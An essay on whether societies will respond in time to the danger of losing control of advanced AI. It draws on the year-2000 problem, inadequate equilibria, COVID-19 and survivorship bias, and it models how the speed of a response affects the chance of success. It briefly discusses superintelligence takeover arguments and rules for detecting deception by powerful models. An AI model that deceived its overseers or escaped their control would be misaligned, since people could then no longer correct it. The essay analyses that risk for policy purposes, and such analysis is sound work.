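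People still dispute how much of this work was needed. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin note that countries and small organisations that had done little also had few problems. Defenders of the work reply that these countries and organisations relied less on old custom-built software and received repaired products from suppliers elsewhere. Some of the errors that were missed did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

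Both sides may be partly right, since the repairs could have been necessary in banks and excessive in schools. Either way, the episode shows that organisations will spend heavily to prevent a problem before it has hurt them. They were protecting themselves, because a firm that ignored the problem risked being unable to pay its staff. By contrast, an AI company that delays a model bears the cost of the delay, while most of the added safety benefits other people.

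### Inadequate equilibria

Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) explains why capable societies leave obvious problems unsolved. One of his examples is the standard American formula for babies fed entirely through a vein, which contained soybean oil and could damage their livers. A fish-oil product available in Europe seemed much safer, but American regulators approved it only in 2018, years after doctors had reported promising results. Yudkowsky describes three causes of such failures, all of which could apply to AI.

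The first is that the people who decide may not bear the consequences of a bad decision. An AI executive who releases a model early may make a fortune, while strangers suffer most of the harm if criminals misuse it. Leigh extends the point to people not yet born, who can't vote, sue or buy insurance against extinction.

This explanation works less well for a disaster that would also kill the executive. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that the United States should pay trillions of dollars to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even if only American lives count. That would save 3 million of its 300 million people on average, which is worth $30 trillion at $10 million a life. A leader who believed in the danger would therefore have ample reason to act, but many leaders don't believe in it.

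The second cause is that knowledge may fail to reach the people who need it. A senator may hear one eminent scientist warn of extinction and another call it a fantasy, and be unable to judge which is right. Governments can partly solve this by employing their own experts, as Britain has. But such experts can settle only what tests can show, and the disagreement is largely about systems nobody has built yet.

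The third cause is a bad equilibrium, in which everyone would gain if all changed together but anyone who changes alone loses. For example, researchers send their best work to expensive journals because other researchers judge them by where they publish. AI companies that want a slower race but are afraid to slow down alone are in the same position. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compares the AI race to long working hours, which persist although productivity has risen eightfold since Keynes predicted a 15-hour week in 1930. The comparison is loose, since many people work longer because they want to buy more.

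Groups sometimes escape a bad equilibrium, as countries did with the ozone treaty. A reformer can use Yudkowsky's three causes to know what to look for, but not to estimate how often societies fail. He also chose his examples because they were failures. One of them, the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy, may have been more complicated than he thought, since inflation stayed below the bank's target for most of the eight years after the bank loosened it.

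### Why AI could be harder than earlier problems

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence combines difficulties that engineers have usually faced separately. Nobody may be able to make repairs once the system is running, as with a space probe after launch. A process that feeds on itself could run faster than its operators can react, as in a nuclear reactor. An intelligent opponent may search for the one case that the designers overlooked, as in computer security. Reactor engineers understand the physics of their reactors, but AI developers largely can't read the inner workings of the systems they train. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a society able to manage each difficulty alone could still fail to manage them together, and they call for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

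These difficulties may not all arrive together. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky imagined a small team building "a brain in a box in a basement" that would improve itself within weeks or hours. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, argues that this now looks very unlikely, because large companies are improving AI over years and in public, which gives people time to study weaker systems and react. His argument weakens the case for expecting no reaction, but it answers the 2025 book less completely, because the last step to superintelligence could still be fast and irreversible after many slower ones.

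Yudkowsky and Soares expect an inadequate response unless people make an exceptional effort. They propose a treaty, which would be pointless if they thought failure was certain whatever people did.

### Two lessons from COVID-19

In 2020 two writers drew apparently opposite lessons for AI from the COVID-19 pandemic. Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, examined the hope that gradual progress in AI would let people learn from experience, act on warnings and agree in time that there was a problem. She argued that the pandemic had offered all three chances and that most institutions had wasted them. Governments had already faced SARS, a related virus, and Western countries had at least a month of warning from China. Most still failed to stock up on protective equipment, and people were dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" as late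 as March.

The June 2020 LessWrong post *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* emphasises how strongly people reacted once the danger was close. This surprised its author, who had expected a feeble response. On 1 March, one forecaster had predicted between 190 and 760 million deaths. British government advisers had doubted that people would obey a lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. European lockdowns cut the number of people each patient infected from three or four to between 0.6 and 0.8.

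Even where governments did little, people became more careful as cases rose and less careful as they fell, which kept this number near 1. The author calls this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to".

The two accounts are compatible, because Krakovna mainly describes preparation and the LessWrong author describes the last-minute reaction. Both think governments prepared badly. The LessWrong author also says that whether a late reaction is enough depends on the hazard. The same measures would have stopped the virus if each patient had infected only 1.5 to 2 people at the start, but they would have failed if each had infected eight.

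One commenter gave a good reason to expect a weaker effect with AI. People who stayed at home in 2020 protected themselves as well as others, so they didn't need anyone else to cooperate. A company that stops training a model gets little protection if its rivals carry on.

Krakovna later became slightly more hopeful. She thought governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which suggested that institutions improve with practice, at least against familiar kinds of danger. But she also noted that Britain had delayed its lockdown against an earlier variant, although officials already knew that acting early worked better.

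### Choosing past cases

All of these arguments depend on a reference class, the group of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge a new one. A later post on COVID-19, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, takes humanity's usual response to potential crises as its reference class, which is broad enough to include both smallpox and the First World War. Someone who compares AI to diseases will probably expect success, while someone who compares it to arms races or profitable pollutants will expect a late response or none.

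Asking which features made earlier responses succeed is more informative. Schubert lists five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, and the table applies them to two successes and to the danger of losing control of AI.

| Condition | Smallpox | Year-2000 problem | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disaster comes too fast for people to react | No | No, the date was known | Possibly |
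| People can't easily tell whether it will happen | No | Partly | Yes |
| Voters have more immediate concerns | Not where the disease was common | Not by the late 1990s | Mostly |
| Rivalry or free-riding gets in the way | Somewhat | Little | Strongly |
| The problem is technically harder than people first thought | Somewhat | No | Unknown |

AI does worse than either success on most of these conditions, though some AI dangers look more like the successes. For example, companies can see AI-enabled fraud, they lose money from it, and they can try again when a defence fails.

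The historical record is also biased because only survivors can study it, so the fact that humanity has never died out is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *The lethal reality hypothesis* argues that a complex system has far more ways to fail than to work, and that civilization needs something to keep it working. A critic could reply that mosquitoes are also complex but very hard to wipe out, because they reproduce and adapt. Societies adapt too, but mostly by learning from harm they have survived.

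Counting near misses can partly correct for this bias. If each nuclear near miss had a 50% chance of killing everyone, only about one in a thousand worlds with ten near misses would survive, so most survivors would remember far fewer. If the chance were 1%, about 90% of those worlds would survive. The researcher Anders Sandberg therefore finds it "weirdly reassuring" that near misses were common when nuclear arsenals were largest. This pattern suggests that something, perhaps the caution of the people involved, usually stops a crisis at the last moment. The inference is tentative because nobody knows how many near misses to expect.

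Lists of failed societies have the opposite bias. Leigh uses Easter Island and Norse Greenland as examples of societies that ignored warnings, but people remember them because they declined. Researchers also now dispute whether Easter Island's population collapsed before Europeans arrived. We can't tell what share of societies responded well from a list of only survivors or only failures.

### Speed and the number of attempts

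Barnett distinguishes reacting from reacting well. In 2023 he thought it clear that governments would regulate AI, and gave a 60% to 90% chance that by 2035 the United States would have sensible rules for detecting deception by the most powerful models. He worried more that legislators would rush into writing bad rules. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that banned getting around copy protection even when the copying itself was legal.

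Barnett's evidence included Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked, so a reaction can also be undone. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett listed ideas that had since made him more optimistic about AI and less inclined to support heavy regulation.

Amodei favoured limited rules early in 2026. In September he called for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. His view changed quickly, but the change has yet to produce a binding limit.

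The faster AI progresses, the fewer chances people have to change course. Suppose a society needs 18 months to turn a clear warning into a working measure, and each measure has a 40% chance of being good enough. The table assumes that the society survives any earlier failures and that the attempts are independent.

| Time from first clear warning to point of no return | Measures completed | Chance that at least one is good enough |
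|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0 | 0% |
| 18 months | 1 | 40% |
| 36 months | 2 | 64% |
| 72 months | 4 | 87% |

The society reacts in every row, but too late in the first. Halving the speed of AI progress would give it 36 months instead of 18 and raise its chance of success from 40% to 64%. Cutting the response time to six months instead would raise the chance to 78%, because the society could then complete three measures in the original 18 months.

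These figures are too optimistic if the attempts fail for the same reason. If 40% of societies can solve the problem and the rest never can, extra attempts don't raise the chance of success. The figures are too pessimistic if people learn from each failure. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the final test allows only one attempt, however many earlier ones people have had. Slower progress would still help by giving people more practice before that test.

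*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that slow progress is more likely to end well than fast progress, but not clearly safer in every respect. One danger is that it gives more countries and companies time to build powerful systems, so more of them have to act well.

The LessWrong author imagines officials offering reassurance about AI for years, then suddenly banning further development just before the crisis, or just after it is too late. A commenter doubted that even a timely ban would last more than several years, because researchers would keep finding ways to build powerful systems with less computing power. A government that imposed a ban would have to spend those years making AI safer, and would need researchers ready to start.
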